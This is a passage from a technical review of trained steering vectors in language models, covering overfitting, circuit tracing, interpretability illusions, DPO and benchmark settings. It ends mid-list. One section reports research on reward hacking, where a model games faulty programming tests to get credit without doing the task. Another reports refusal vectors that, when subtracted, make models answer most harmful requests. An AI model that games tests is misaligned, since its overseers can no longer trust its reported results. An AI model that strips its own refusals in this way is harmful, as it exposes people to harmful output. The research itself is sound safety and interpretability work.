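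Overfitting to a phrase during training is probably not the cause, because an untrained vector made from contrasting examples had the same effect. Dunefsky and Cohan also measured how unlikely each kind of text was under the base version of Gemma, the model before its training as a chatbot. Text that stuck to the false story was much less likely than text that suddenly switched to the truth. The tendency to correct the story may therefore come from the model's original training and be unaffected by a vector aimed at one phrase.

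### Other models and larger models

Cao and colleagues reported in 2024 that their BiPO vectors also worked on other models and on fine-tuned versions of the original. This makes it less likely that the vectors had fitted quirks of one model. They could still have fitted the style of the training responses, because a preference for certain phrases could carry over just as well.

Turner, Kurzeja, Orr and Elson (2025) tried the method on a production model in *Steering Gemini using BiPO vectors*. They trained vectors, some on a single example, to improve answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors no longer beat prompting.

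This result matters for anyone deciding whether to use BiPO, but it doesn't establish overfitting. A vector can generalize well and still do worse than a good prompt, especially on a model that follows instructions well. To attribute the result to the training data, we would need to know whether the vectors did better on their training questions than on the test questions.

### Stopping once an example is learned

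In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) limited how far a steering vector can fit any one example. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it, for instance by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. They studied reward hacking in Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with faulty tests that no honest solution can pass.

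Their training data are small and narrow. They collected 108 sentences in which the model commits to cheating, all from 13 transcripts, and trained the vector to make these less likely. It also had to make six fixed sentences more likely, in which the model refuses to cheat and promises to submit an honest attempt. The loss is

loss = Σ max(0, L − 5)²

Each L is the loss on one sentence after one prompt. It is the language-modelling loss for sentences the vector should encourage, and −Σ log(1 − p) for sentences it should discourage, where p is the steered model's probability for each token. A sentence stops affecting the vector once its L falls to 5, and affects it again if L rises back above 5.

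For a 20-token sentence, a loss of 5 means that a typical token has a probability of about 78% if the sentence is one to encourage, or about 22% if it is one to discourage. The squaring also gives more weight to the sentences furthest from the target. If three sentences have losses of 30, 6 and 4, their effects on the vector are weighted 25 to 1 to 0. The plain language-modelling loss would weight all three equally and keep reducing the loss of 4.

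Meek and colleagues introduced the target to keep the vector from optimizing some of the examples "into incoherence". Their reasoning is plausible, since training a vector further on sentences it has already learned may make it worse at everything else. But they report no comparison with a vector trained without the target. They also stopped after 25 updates and, for the version that is simply added to the activations, capped the vector's length at 24. Either limit could prevent the same problem, so the target's contribution is unknown.

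The resulting vector did generalize to new programming tasks. The unsteered model cheated in 27% of 60 attempts, while the model steered with the trained vector at strength 16 never cheated. On versions of the tasks with correct tests, the steered model solved 82% and the unsteered model 75%, but this difference could be due to chance. Training wasn't necessary for this result, because the difference-in-means vector also eliminated cheating at some strengths, and at one of them the model solved 77% of the tasks with correct tests.

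The more revealing test used 309 requests unrelated to programming. Meek and colleagues also trained a second vector for this test, using six shorter sentences that express a refusal to cheat but don't mention submitting anything. They used a language model to check whether each answer was a hack or degenerate.

| Vector added | Strength | Hacks | Degenerate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 42% | 4% |
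| Difference in means | 24 | 28% | 1% |
| Trained to refuse and submit | 20 | 23% | 11% |
| Trained to refuse | 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Trained to refuse | 28 | 6% | 11% |

The vector trained on the longer sentences did worse on both counts than the refusal vector at strength 24. A promise to submit one's work makes sense in a programming task but not in response to most other requests, and the vector had apparently learned it along with the refusal. This is direct evidence that the wording of the training responses affects how well a vector transfers. More programming transcripts wouldn't have helped, because they would all have been paired with the same six sentences.

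Unlike AxBench, the table compares trained and untrained vectors of equal length. Meek and colleagues scaled all these vectors to length 1 before multiplying by the strength, and added them at the same layer. At strength 24, the trained refusal vector prevented more than twice as many hacks as the untrained difference in means, but 6% of its answers were degenerate, compared with 1% for the difference in means. The direction of the vector therefore matters here as well as its length. Whether training gives a worse trade-off is less clear, because the trained vector at a lower strength might have matched the untrained one on both measures.

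### Dropout and training a region

Dropout, a standard defense against overfitting in neural networks, sets a random share of the numbers in a computation to zero at each training step so that the result can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Wu and colleagues included dropout rates of 0 and 10% in their search for training settings. On the Gemma-2 models, the selected settings included dropout for two of the six steering vectors, and for eight of the twelve cases using LoRA or LoReFT, two methods with more trainable parameters.

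This pattern would make sense if the larger methods overfit more. But Wu and colleagues tuned on only three concepts, and the best scores of identical runs differed by up to 0.05, so some of these choices may reflect noise. They don't report how dropout affected the gap between training and test performance.

Another approach is to train over a region of activations. An ordinary steering vector moves an activation to a single point, and training measures the loss only there. Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Learning Distribution-wise Control in Representation Space for Language Models*, also learned a spread around the edited activation and sampled points from it during training, so an edit that works only at one precise point would have a high loss. This did better than editing to single points on commonsense and arithmetic reasoning benchmarks.

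The idea seems well suited to small training sets, because the random draws keep the vector from relying on an exact match with a few responses. But those experiments adapted models to reasoning tasks and didn't train concept vectors on 72 examples. In the closest test on AxBench, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the steering direction. The small benefit they found may understate how much noise can reduce overfitting, because they also added it during generation, where it could lower the quality of the text. A better test would add the noise only during training and compare the loss on held-out responses with and without it.

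## Does a trained vector use the model's own mechanism?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues claim that trained vectors impose preferences on a model without using its own mechanisms. The losses allow this, because a vector gets a low loss if it makes the right responses likely, whether or not it matches the way the model itself represents the concept.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the layers above use only the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) then have the same effect on the model's output, so no loss based on that output can favor one over the other. Yet their cosine similarity is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the second vector is more than three times as long. The gradient on the second entry is always zero, so without weight decay, which neither Wu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues used, training leaves that entry at its initial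 value.

The extra entry is harmless here because the later layers don't respond to it. The objection applies when the later layers respond to both entries, but the second is zero on every ordinary input, so the model only ever uses the first. Adding (0, 1) might then produce the same text as adding (1, 0), but through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. The losses don't distinguish these two vectors, and a person reading the answers can't either.

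Real models show this kind of ambiguity. In experiments on two models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a component at right angles to a steering vector, or obtaining the vector by another method, produced equivalent effects on behavior. Steering works reliably, but the paper concludes that its success alone doesn't justify claiming that a vector represents a concept. The experiments covered only middle layers and didn't directly check that the models ignore the added components.

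The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a more favorable view of steering, arguing that if pushing along a direction consistently changes a behavior, this is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences that behavior. The two views are compatible. The vector (1, 3) changes the output because of its (1, 0) component, so its success shows that some part of the vector matters, but not which part or whether the model uses that part without steering.

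### Swapping activations between inputs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a stricter test of a model's mechanism than adding a vector. Researchers start with a guess about a variable that the model computes, such as whether two objects in the input are the same, and search for the part of the activation that stores it.

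A swap, or interchange intervention, tests whether a particular part of the activation stores "same" or "different". Researchers run the model on an input with two different objects and save that part of the activation. They then run the model on an input with two identical objects, but overwrite the same part with the saved value. If that part does store "same" or "different", the model should now answer as if the identical objects were different, and everything else about that input should stay as it was.

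The variable could lie along a diagonal direction rather than in particular entries of the activation. The method therefore multiplies the activation by a rotation matrix, swaps the first few entries of the result, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs after the swaps match what the hypothetical algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay frozen. The usual score for this match is interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model as in the hypothetical algorithm.

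Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether objects are equal and one on whether one word entails another. But they could break the entailment representation down into representations of the individual words, so despite the perfect alignment, the network may not have stored entailment as a single variable. They couldn't break down the equality representation this way.

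The original method also required a manual search for the number of entries to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the idea to the language model Alpaca, replaced this search with a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that is also learned by gradient descent.

Swaps are stricter than steering because the new value always comes from the model's own activation on a real input. In the two-entry example, swapping only the second entry does nothing because that entry is zero in both runs, whereas adding (0, 1) changes the output. A swap can therefore reveal when a vector relies entirely on a direction the model doesn't use. This is presumably why Bao, Zhang and colleagues propose distributed interchange interventions as part of their alternative to the usual objectives.

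### The interpretability illusion

Distributed alignment search also uses gradient descent on outputs, however, so it is open to a version of the same criticism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) makes this argument and shows how a search for the best direction to swap can settle on one that works through a normally dormant path.

In an invented example, a model has to name the city a landmark is in, and the activation again has two entries. The first is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second entry, and a positive value there makes "Paris" more likely. That entry is zero on every ordinary input, so the model normally gets its answer from somewhere else.

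The Colosseum has the activation (−1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower has (1, 0). Replacing the Colosseum's first entry with the Eiffel Tower's gives (1, 0), but the output stays the same because no layer reads that entry. Swapping the second entry changes nothing because it is 0 for both. But swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and the model now leans towards placing the Colosseum in Paris. The two inputs differ only in the unread entry, and the diagonal swap carries that difference into the dormant second entry. The reverse swap, from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower, gives (0, −1), which makes "Paris" less likely. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the model stores the city along the diagonal.

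A steering vector can use a dormant path even more easily, because it adds the same amount for every input. It doesn't need information from the unread entry, so it can be (0, 1).

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the method for finding illusions can reject explanations that its proponents accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credited the examples with advancing the field. Wu is also the lead author of the RePS paper.

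The reply makes it harder to call a given direction an illusion, but the arithmetic of the example still holds. Gradient descent can use a dormant path if one exists and helps lower the loss. Finding out whether trained steering vectors do this requires tracing their effects through the model.

### Tracing three refusal vectors

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether trained vectors use the model's own mechanism, using refusal as the behaviour. They compared a difference-in-means vector with one trained on the language-modelling objective and one trained on a preference objective (the adding part of RePS). All three vectors act at layer 15 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 12 in Llama-3.2-3B. Adding a vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it should make it answer harmful ones.

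| Vector | Gemma: harmful requests answered | Gemma: harmless requests answered | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 99% | 2% | 100% |
| Difference in means | 80% | 0% | 85% | 3% |
| Language modelling | 84% | 3% | 83% | 0% |
| Preference | 80% | 0% | 81% | 0% |

The vectors have nearly the same effect but point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. We would expect such low similarities if training had found its own way to produce refusals, but they don't prove that it did, because the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) in the earlier example worked in exactly the same way with a cosine similarity of 0.32.

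Cheng and colleagues looked at the connections between the model's components to tell the two possibilities apart. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. These components all write to the residual stream, so we can treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. Gemma-2-2B has 8,790 edges above the steered layer, and Llama-3.2-3B has 124,441.

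They measured the importance of an edge in the following way:

1. Take a response that the steered model wrote, and run the same text through the model with and without steering.
2. Find the positions where the two runs favor different next tokens, for example "I" (as in "I cannot") with steering and "Sure" without it. The score at such a position is the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice.
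3. In the unsteered run, replace the value that passes along one edge with its value from the steered run. The edge's importance is the resulting rise in the score, averaged over positions and responses.

Doing step 3 separately for every edge would take too long, so they estimated the rise from gradients at ten steering strengths between zero and full. They also repeated the procedure with responses that the unsteered model wrote, and measured the shift away from the steered behavior.

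A circuit consists of the most important edges that form complete paths from the steered layer to the output. To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steered the model but held every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the share of the steering effect that remains. If the score is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the steering, the faithfulness is 8.5 / 10, or 85%. With the difference-in-means vector, circuits reached their 85% threshold with about 10% of the edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen3-8B, a model for which they didn't train vectors. The edges outside the circuit carried almost none of the effect.

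Cheng and colleagues found that the three vectors had nearly the same circuits. For any two vectors, about 90% or more of the edges in the smaller circuit were also in the larger one. A circuit found with the difference-in-means vector preserved most of the effect of the trained vectors, and vice versa. A random circuit with twice as many edges preserved less than 10% of the effect.

Random edges are a weak baseline. On Gemma, the difference-in-means circuit has 900 edges. Based on the percentages Cheng and colleagues report, these include about 92 of the 100 edges into the output and about two thirds of the 594 edges into feed-forward blocks. Any vector that changes the text might need most of these. Two circuits with the same number of edges of each type, but otherwise chosen at random, would share about 44% of their edges, which is still far below the observed 90%. A better baseline would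 be the circuit of a vector for something unrelated, such as casinos, added at the same layer. If that circuit also shared 90% of its edges with the refusal circuits, we would learn how steering in general travels through the model, but little about refusal.

### What the vector changes in attention

A vector can change which tokens attention heads attend to, through their queries and keys, or what information they pass on, through their values. For each of the three vectors, at most one of the 100 most important edges on Gemma led to a query or key. On Llama, the share of the top 1,000 edges that led to a query or key was about 8% for the language-modelling and difference-in-means vectors and 11% for the preference vector.

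Cheng and colleagues then tested the difference directly. At every generation step, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and made the steered model use them. In other tests, they removed the vector's effects on other parts of the model. The table shows how much of the vector's effect on whether the model answered or refused disappeared in each test, averaged over harmful and harmless requests and three models.

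| What they blocked | Average loss, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| All effects on attention weights | 8.8 |
| All effects on attention values | 64.0 |
| Direct effect on attention values | 47.0 |
| Direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2 |

Steering therefore worked mostly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and changes in their attention weights mattered little. In the example from Bao and colleagues, a full-sequence vector made every token attend to the marker that opens the text. If refusal is typical, a vector can steer without this disturbance, and a method that prevented it might keep the concept with less damage. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the blocking tests only with the difference-in-means vector, and they measured refusals, so the tests don't show whether using saved attention weights would restore a model's arithmetic ability.

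The direct effect on attention values can also show what a vector does. Each head multiplies the vector by its own fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the size of this contribution varies between prompts. Multiplying the contribution by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it favors.

On Gemma, the language-modelling vector itself looks like noise, and the tokens it most favors include "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". But one head in layer 16 turns it into a contribution that favors "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and a head in layer 23 favors the beginnings of "wouldn't", "don't" and "isn't". The layer 16 head produced words related to "forbidden" with all three vectors. This is perhaps the best evidence that trained vectors use the model's own mechanism, because the loss rewarded only the text of refusals, not a vector that these heads would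 convert into words about prohibition.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues picked the words by hand from the top 20 for each head, and the full lists contain junk such as "DockStyle", a programming term. The vectors also differ at some heads. For example, one head in layer 25 favored words about harm with the difference-in-means and preference vectors, but not with the language-modelling vector.

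### Removing most of the vector

Cheng and colleagues investigated why the three vectors point in such different directions if they share a mechanism. They set entries of the vectors to zero, keeping those to which the steered model's choice of token was most sensitive. Most of the effect survived after they removed about 85% of the entries on Gemma, 96% on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

For example, the language-modelling vector on Gemma worked almost as well with 90% of its entries set to zero. The model answered 82% of harmful requests when this reduced vector was subtracted and only 4% of harmless ones when it was added, compared with 84% and 3% for the complete vector. When the same number of entries were instead zeroed at random, the model answered only 18% of the harmful requests and refused few of the harmless ones.

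This looks like the two-entry example on a larger scale. A vector has a few hundred entries that matter and a couple of thousand that hardly do, and two vectors can differ in the second group and still produce the same behavior. The entries that remained in the three vectors also overlapped far more than expected by chance.

That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the method selects entries mostly by the model's sensitivity to them rather than by the vector's own values. Since all three vectors steer the same model towards the same behavior, the method is bound to select some of the same entries from each. Cheng and colleagues chose not to report cosine similarities between the reduced vectors, which would have shown whether the surviving entries also agree in sign and size.

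Very sparse vectors also lost most of their ability to cause refusals, though they could still prevent them. On Llama, Cheng and colleagues reduced the difference-in-means vector to 9 of its 3,072 entries. Subtracting it still made the model answer 83% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 87% for the complete vector. But when they added it to induce refusals, the model still answered 96% of harmless requests. Inducing and preventing refusals evidently don't depend on exactly the same entries.

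Removing the unneeded entries does not appear to reduce the side effects of steering. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. On a large collection of mostly web and book text, Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the complete difference-in-means vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries set to zero. Perplexity also rose on Llama and Qwen. At least for these untrained vectors, the entries that produce refusals also seem to cause the side effects.

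### How far the refusal results go

Vectors trained with two different losses and vectors made by a method with no loss work through nearly the same edges. Training on outputs therefore doesn't necessarily give a vector its own route through the model. If the vector trained with the preference objective used a dormant path for refusal, its circuit should have looked different from the others.

These results don't show that the shared route is the one the model takes when it refuses a harmful request without steering. Every circuit in the study describes the difference between a steered and an unsteered run, so all three vectors could share an artificial route. One could check this by building a circuit from unsteered runs on harmful and harmless requests and comparing it with the steered circuits. The study also covers only what happens after the steered layer, so it doesn't establish whether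 the vectors resemble what the earlier layers normally write into the residual stream.

The trained vectors weren't fully independent of the untrained one either. Cheng and colleagues steered the model with the untrained difference-in-means vector to get training examples in which it answers harmful requests, so the trained vectors partly learned to reproduce text generated with the untrained vector. This doesn't pass on any activations, but vectors that lead to the same opening words may share edges near the output simply because those words are the same.

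Refusal is also an unusual choice for judging trained vectors, because training brought almost no benefit over the untrained vector, which already made the models answer at least 80% of harmful requests. On AxBench, trained vectors score more than twice as high as the difference in means, and the study does not address where that advantage comes from. A casino vector, for example, might use the model's representation of gambling and also directly raise the probability of words like "stakes". The study covered only small models, one behavior and one layer per model, so it does not rule out such a mixture. Repeating the analysis on a few dozen AxBench concepts would be the obvious next step.

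### Detecting the concept

AxBench vectors offer some indirect evidence. If a vector matches the model's representation of a concept, its dot product with the model's activations should be higher on texts that contain the concept than on texts that don't. Wu and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The area is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

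On the Gemma-2 models, the language-modelling vectors detected concepts better than the RePS vectors, even though they pointed in similar directions and steered less well. The training loss does not include detection, so a vector that detects its concept must have learned something about how the model represents the input. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is the meaning of individual words. If so, a gambling vector may be detecting casino words more than the idea of gambling.

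The language-modelling vector is not necessarily the more faithful one. In the example with (1, 0) and (1, 3), suppose the second entry is high whenever a text mentions the concept, but no later layer uses it. The vector (1, 3) is then the better detector because of an entry that doesn't affect the output.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions along which texts with a concept score higher, but which suppress the concept when added to the activations. The paper suggests this may explain why an earlier method, which steers the outputs of individual attention heads, works for only some combinations of model and concept. The finding also makes simple comparisons between a trained vector and "the model's representation" unreliable, since the direction that best detects a concept may be the wrong one for producing it.

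### Subtracting the vector

Suppression is another useful test, because the language-modelling objective trains a vector only for addition. If the vector acts on something the model uses to produce the concept, subtracting it should help remove the concept from an answer that would otherwise contain it. There is no strong reason to expect this if the vector only makes certain phrases more likely.

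Wu and colleagues rewrote the AxBench test instructions to call for the concept, then subtracted the vector while the model answered. They reversed the concept score, so an answer without the concept got 2, and combined it with the instruction and fluency scores as usual. For comparison, they gave the model a system prompt telling it to avoid the concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
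| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Language modelling | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Both kinds of vector suppress concepts to some extent, though less well than a prompt. The language-modelling vector scored slightly higher than RePS on all four Gemma-2 subsets, even though it wasn't trained to remove concepts. RePS scored higher only on the Gemma-3 models. RePS training does include removal, but it uses a projection, while the test subtracts the vector, so RePS wasn't trained on exactly this task either.

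These scores are hard to interpret as evidence about mechanisms. Wu and colleagues don't report a score for the model without a vector or system prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 0.940 on Gemma-3-27B is due to the vector. A vector could also suppress a concept by lowering the logits of its words, in the same crude way that a strong vector raises them.

One of their sample answers suggests something like this. Gemma-3-12B was asked for instructions on wrapping a present, written entirely in capital letters. With a trained vector for capital letters subtracted, it introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters" and then wrote the guide in ordinary type. The vector removed the capitals but did not change how the model described the task. A system prompt that worked would presumably have changed both. This is only one example, and a formatting rule is a poor stand-in for a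 concept like gambling, but it shows that a vector can change a behavior without changing everything in the model that goes with it.

### Preference training of whole models

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of preference training that updates all of a model's weights. In *D-STEER*, they argue that DPO, the fine-tuning method that BiPO's formula is based on, teaches a model to behave as if it held certain values without teaching it to believe in them. In their account, DPO amounts to adding one steering vector to the model's activations and leaves its internal organization mostly intact.

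Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens. With h as the final activation and e as a token's output vector, the definition of a logit gives

log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = h · (e_preferred − e_rejected)

To raise this difference most quickly, h has to move along e_preferred − e_rejected, and that direction doesn't depend on the prompt.

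Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two sets of human preferences and recorded the final activations for the same prompts before and after training. They averaged the changes over all prompts into a single vector. The change for an individual prompt typically had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with this average. When they subtracted the average from the trained model's activations, its scores fell almost to the original model's level. They also moved the original model's activations towards the preferred tokens, which improved its alignment scores up to a point, but moving them further made the answers drift away from the request.

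The experiments are good evidence that a single direction accounts for much of what DPO changed in the final layer, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion about belief. The final activation determines the model's next-token prediction, so any change in behavior has to show up there, even one that results from a thorough reorganization of the earlier layers. The derivation also isn't specific to preferences, because the language-modelling loss pushes the final activation along a difference of token vectors too, from the average of the tokens the model predicted towards the correct one.

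A cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 also means that 8% to 15% of the squared length of a typical change lies outside the shared direction. This remainder differs from prompt to prompt, as one would expect if it depends on the content of the request. It could still matter despite its small size, because a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect when most directions have little influence on the model's output.

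Raina and colleagues measured behavior and geometry, not belief. A test of belief might check whether the model answers consistently when someone rephrases a question or changes the circumstances. Raina and colleagues recommend this kind of consistency as a goal for future training methods, but they didn't test for it. A change along one direction also isn't necessarily superficial. Cheng and colleagues build on earlier research that found a single direction can represent refusal, and their results suggest that many attention heads turn that direction into meaningful content.

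Even if D-STEER is right about DPO, it gives no reason to prefer untrained steering vectors. If a shift along one direction can only change behavior, that limits every steering vector, trained or not.

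## How much results depend on strength, layer and settings

A steering vector's score depends on the strength, layer and training settings as well as the training objective. Some of these choices change the score more than switching objectives does, so they can determine which objective looks better.

### Choosing a strength for each vector

After training, AxBench chooses the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and scores the vector on five others, a procedure called factor selection. Each vector needs its own search because, as Bao and colleagues point out, the best factor differs between vectors.

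The procedure generates ten answers at each strength, or 140 per vector, and gives each answer three grades. For a subset of 500 concepts, that makes 70,000 answers and 210,000 grades. Wu and colleagues needed 5 to 8 minutes to train a RePS vector. Generating its test answers took up to 5 minutes, or 5 to 10 minutes for the longer answers on Gemma-3. Finding the right strength can take about as long as training the vector.

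Five answers are also a small sample for choosing a strength. Suppose each answer scores either 1.2 or 0, and two thirds score 1.2 at one strength but only half do at another. The first strength has the higher true average, 0.8 against 0.6. But with five answers at each, the second has the higher sample average 19% of the time and ties 22% of the time.

Reporting the score on separate instructions at least keeps a lucky choice of strength from inflating it. If all 14 strengths had a true average of 0.6, and the answers at different strengths were independent, the highest of the 14 measured averages would still be 0.96 or more about 95% of the time. The expected average for that strength on the other five instructions would be 0.6.

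Picking the wrong strength lowers the reported score, especially for vectors that work only in a narrow range of strengths, so AxBench favors vectors that work over a wider range. The random errors largely average out over 500 concepts, but someone who needs a single vector should test it on more than five prompts.

Researchers also have to choose a range of steering strengths. Wu and colleagues tested 2 to 50 on Gemma-2 and 20 to 400 on Gemma-3, aiming to make the added vector about as long as a typical activation. They found that the range could affect performance.

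### The layer

Wu and colleagues trained vectors at seven layers of the Gemma-3 models, from 14 to 38, and found that how well the vectors steered varied drastically by layer. They chose layer 22 for the 12-billion-parameter model and layer 24 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

On Gemma-2, AxBench fixes the layers in advance. For the 9-billion-weight model, Wu and colleagues tuned their settings at layers 16, 20 and 24, then also used the best settings at layer 31. RePS scored 0.892 at layer 20 but 0.624 at layer 31, a drop of 30%, and the score for the language-modelling objective dropped by 26%. The two layers were tested on different concepts, but the two sets seem about equally difficult, since a steering prompt scored 1.075 on one and 1.072 on the other.

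The difference in means, which has no training settings, lost 51% between the same two layers, so the loss can't be put down simply to settings that didn't suit layer 31. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference in means lost 40% from layer 10 to layer 20, while RePS lost 20% and the language-modelling objective lost 14%. The trained vectors were less sensitive to the layer than the untrained one, so this part of the instability doesn't come from the training objective.

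### Tuning on three concepts

For each layer, Wu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two batch sizes, two learning rates, three numbers of passes through the data, and training with or without dropout. They tested three layers on Gemma-2 and seven on Gemma-3, so each pairing of a method with an objective took 72 runs on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3. They report about 1,000 runs in total.

Tuning required so many runs that they used only three concepts: online gambling, biochemical compounds, and names and places connected with legal cases. They drew ten concepts at random, trained a RePS vector for each, and kept the three whose scores at different strengths best tracked the average. The three are therefore typical of RePS vectors, but may be less typical of vectors trained with other objectives. None of them concerns code or mathematics, where the vectors later did worst.

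The equal budget makes the comparison fairer, but the search range may still suit some objectives better than others. Only two learning rates were tried for the steering vectors, 0.04 and 0.08. All three objectives did best with 0.04 on Gemma-2-2B and with 0.08 on Gemma-2-9B. With only two values tried, we can't tell whether a lower or higher one would have been better. For BiPO, even the lower value was 80 times the peak learning rate that Cao and colleagues used in the original work.

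Wu and colleagues also ran two configurations three times each with different random seeds. The best scores differed by at most 0.05, and they considered this stable enough to use a single seed for all the main experiments. However, four of the six differences between RePS and the language-modelling objective are smaller than 0.05. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, RePS scored 1.230 and the language-modelling objective 1.219. The main scores average over 100 or 500 concepts, so they should vary less between runs than scores on three concepts. But if tuning picked a poor setting by chance, that setting would affect every concept in the main experiment. RePS scored higher in all six comparisons, so it probably has a real advantage with these settings, though often a small one.

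Methods with more trainable parameters were harder to tune on the larger models. On Gemma-3-27B, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, scored 0.974 with the language-modelling objective and 0.982 with RePS, compared with 1.228 and 1.269 for the steering vectors. The best learning rate for LoRA with RePS was 0.04 on the 12-billion-parameter model but 0.001 on the 27-billion-parameter one, while the steering vectors did well with 0.04 or 0.08 on both.

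On Gemma-3-27B, LoReFT scored 0.129 with the language-modelling objective and only 0.436 with RePS. Wu and colleagues report both scores in their main results, but they write in their list of settings that they excluded LoReFT from benchmarking on this model because tuning it would have taken impractically many runs. Both scores are therefore best read as results of an untuned method.

Overfitting is another possible cause of the 0.129 score, but it doesn't explain the score alone. Bao and colleagues found that even a version of LoReFT with far fewer trainable parameters could overfit the 72 examples on Gemma-2-2B, steering answers to the training instructions but not to new ones. However, the full LoReFT scored as high as 0.805 on the same model with the same number of examples.

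### The steering factor during training

The largest differences on AxBench come from how researchers set the steering factor during training. Wu and colleagues introduced factor sampling, which draws a new factor at every training step. On Gemma-2, they drew from ten values between 2 and 20. Bao and colleagues instead used joint training, which learns the factor together with the direction, so researchers don't have to select a strength afterwards. The table compares these methods with training at a fixed factor.

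| Objective | Factor during training | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling (AxBench paper) | 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| BiPO (Wu and colleagues) | 1 or −1 | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Language modelling (Wu and colleagues) | Sampled from 2 to 20 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS (Wu and colleagues) | Sampled from 2 to 20 | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Language modelling (Bao and colleagues) | Learned | 0.736 | 0.821 |
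| Preference (Bao and colleagues) | Learned | 0.769 | 0.886 |

The preference objective RePS beats the language-modelling objective by about 0.1 when factors are sampled, but its lead shrinks to 0.03 on the smaller model and 0.07 on the larger one when factors are learned. The language-modelling objective scores from 0.024 to 0.821 on Gemma-2-9B, depending on who trained the vector and how. Joint training generally did better than factor sampling followed by factor selection, except with the preference objective on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-32B, joint training raised the language-modelling score from 0.798 to 0.919.

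Wu and colleagues explain the benefit of factor sampling by the size of the activations, which tends to grow from layer to layer. If steering well at some layer requires adding a vector of length 200, the trained vector has to grow to length 200 at factor 1, but only to length 20 at factor 10. A later layer may require a longer addition, so a learning rate that works at one layer can be too low at another. Choosing factors to match the size of the activations removes much of this problem.

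Length can't fully explain the very low scores at factor 1, because factor selection can scale up a vector that is too short. Those vectors must also have pointed in a poor direction, unless the right strength lay outside the tested range. Sampling may also improve the direction, because it trains the vector at ten strengths instead of one, and a direction that lowers the loss at only one strength would do badly at the others.

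In the tuning runs of Wu and colleagues, scores varied significantly more without factor sampling than with it. Sampling therefore makes a bad result less likely when the settings are not quite right, but it doesn't necessarily improve the best result. If a few runs at a fixed factor matched the best runs with sampling, the very low scores in the AxBench paper would reflect how hard fixed-factor vectors are to tune, and a longer search might have raised them.

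### Is BiPO weaker, or trained with worse settings?

In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, BiPO scored less than a third as high as the language-modelling objective. They attribute this to the comparison with the unsteered model in BiPO's loss. But BiPO was the only method they trained at a fixed strength, which could also explain the gap. The language-modelling objective did worse than BiPO when the AxBench paper used a fixed factor of 1. On Gemma-2-9B, BiPO scored 0.217, which is nine times the language-modelling score at factor 1 and 28% of the score with sampled factors.

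Neither comparison isolates the objective. The two language-modelling results differ in tuning as well as in the factor. In their own comparison on Gemma-2-9B, BiPO and the language-modelling objective had the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Apart from the loss, these runs differed in three ways:

- BiPO trained at strengths of 1 and −1, while the language-modelling objective used factors from 2 to 20.
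- BiPO trained with 10% dropout, and the language-modelling objective without dropout.
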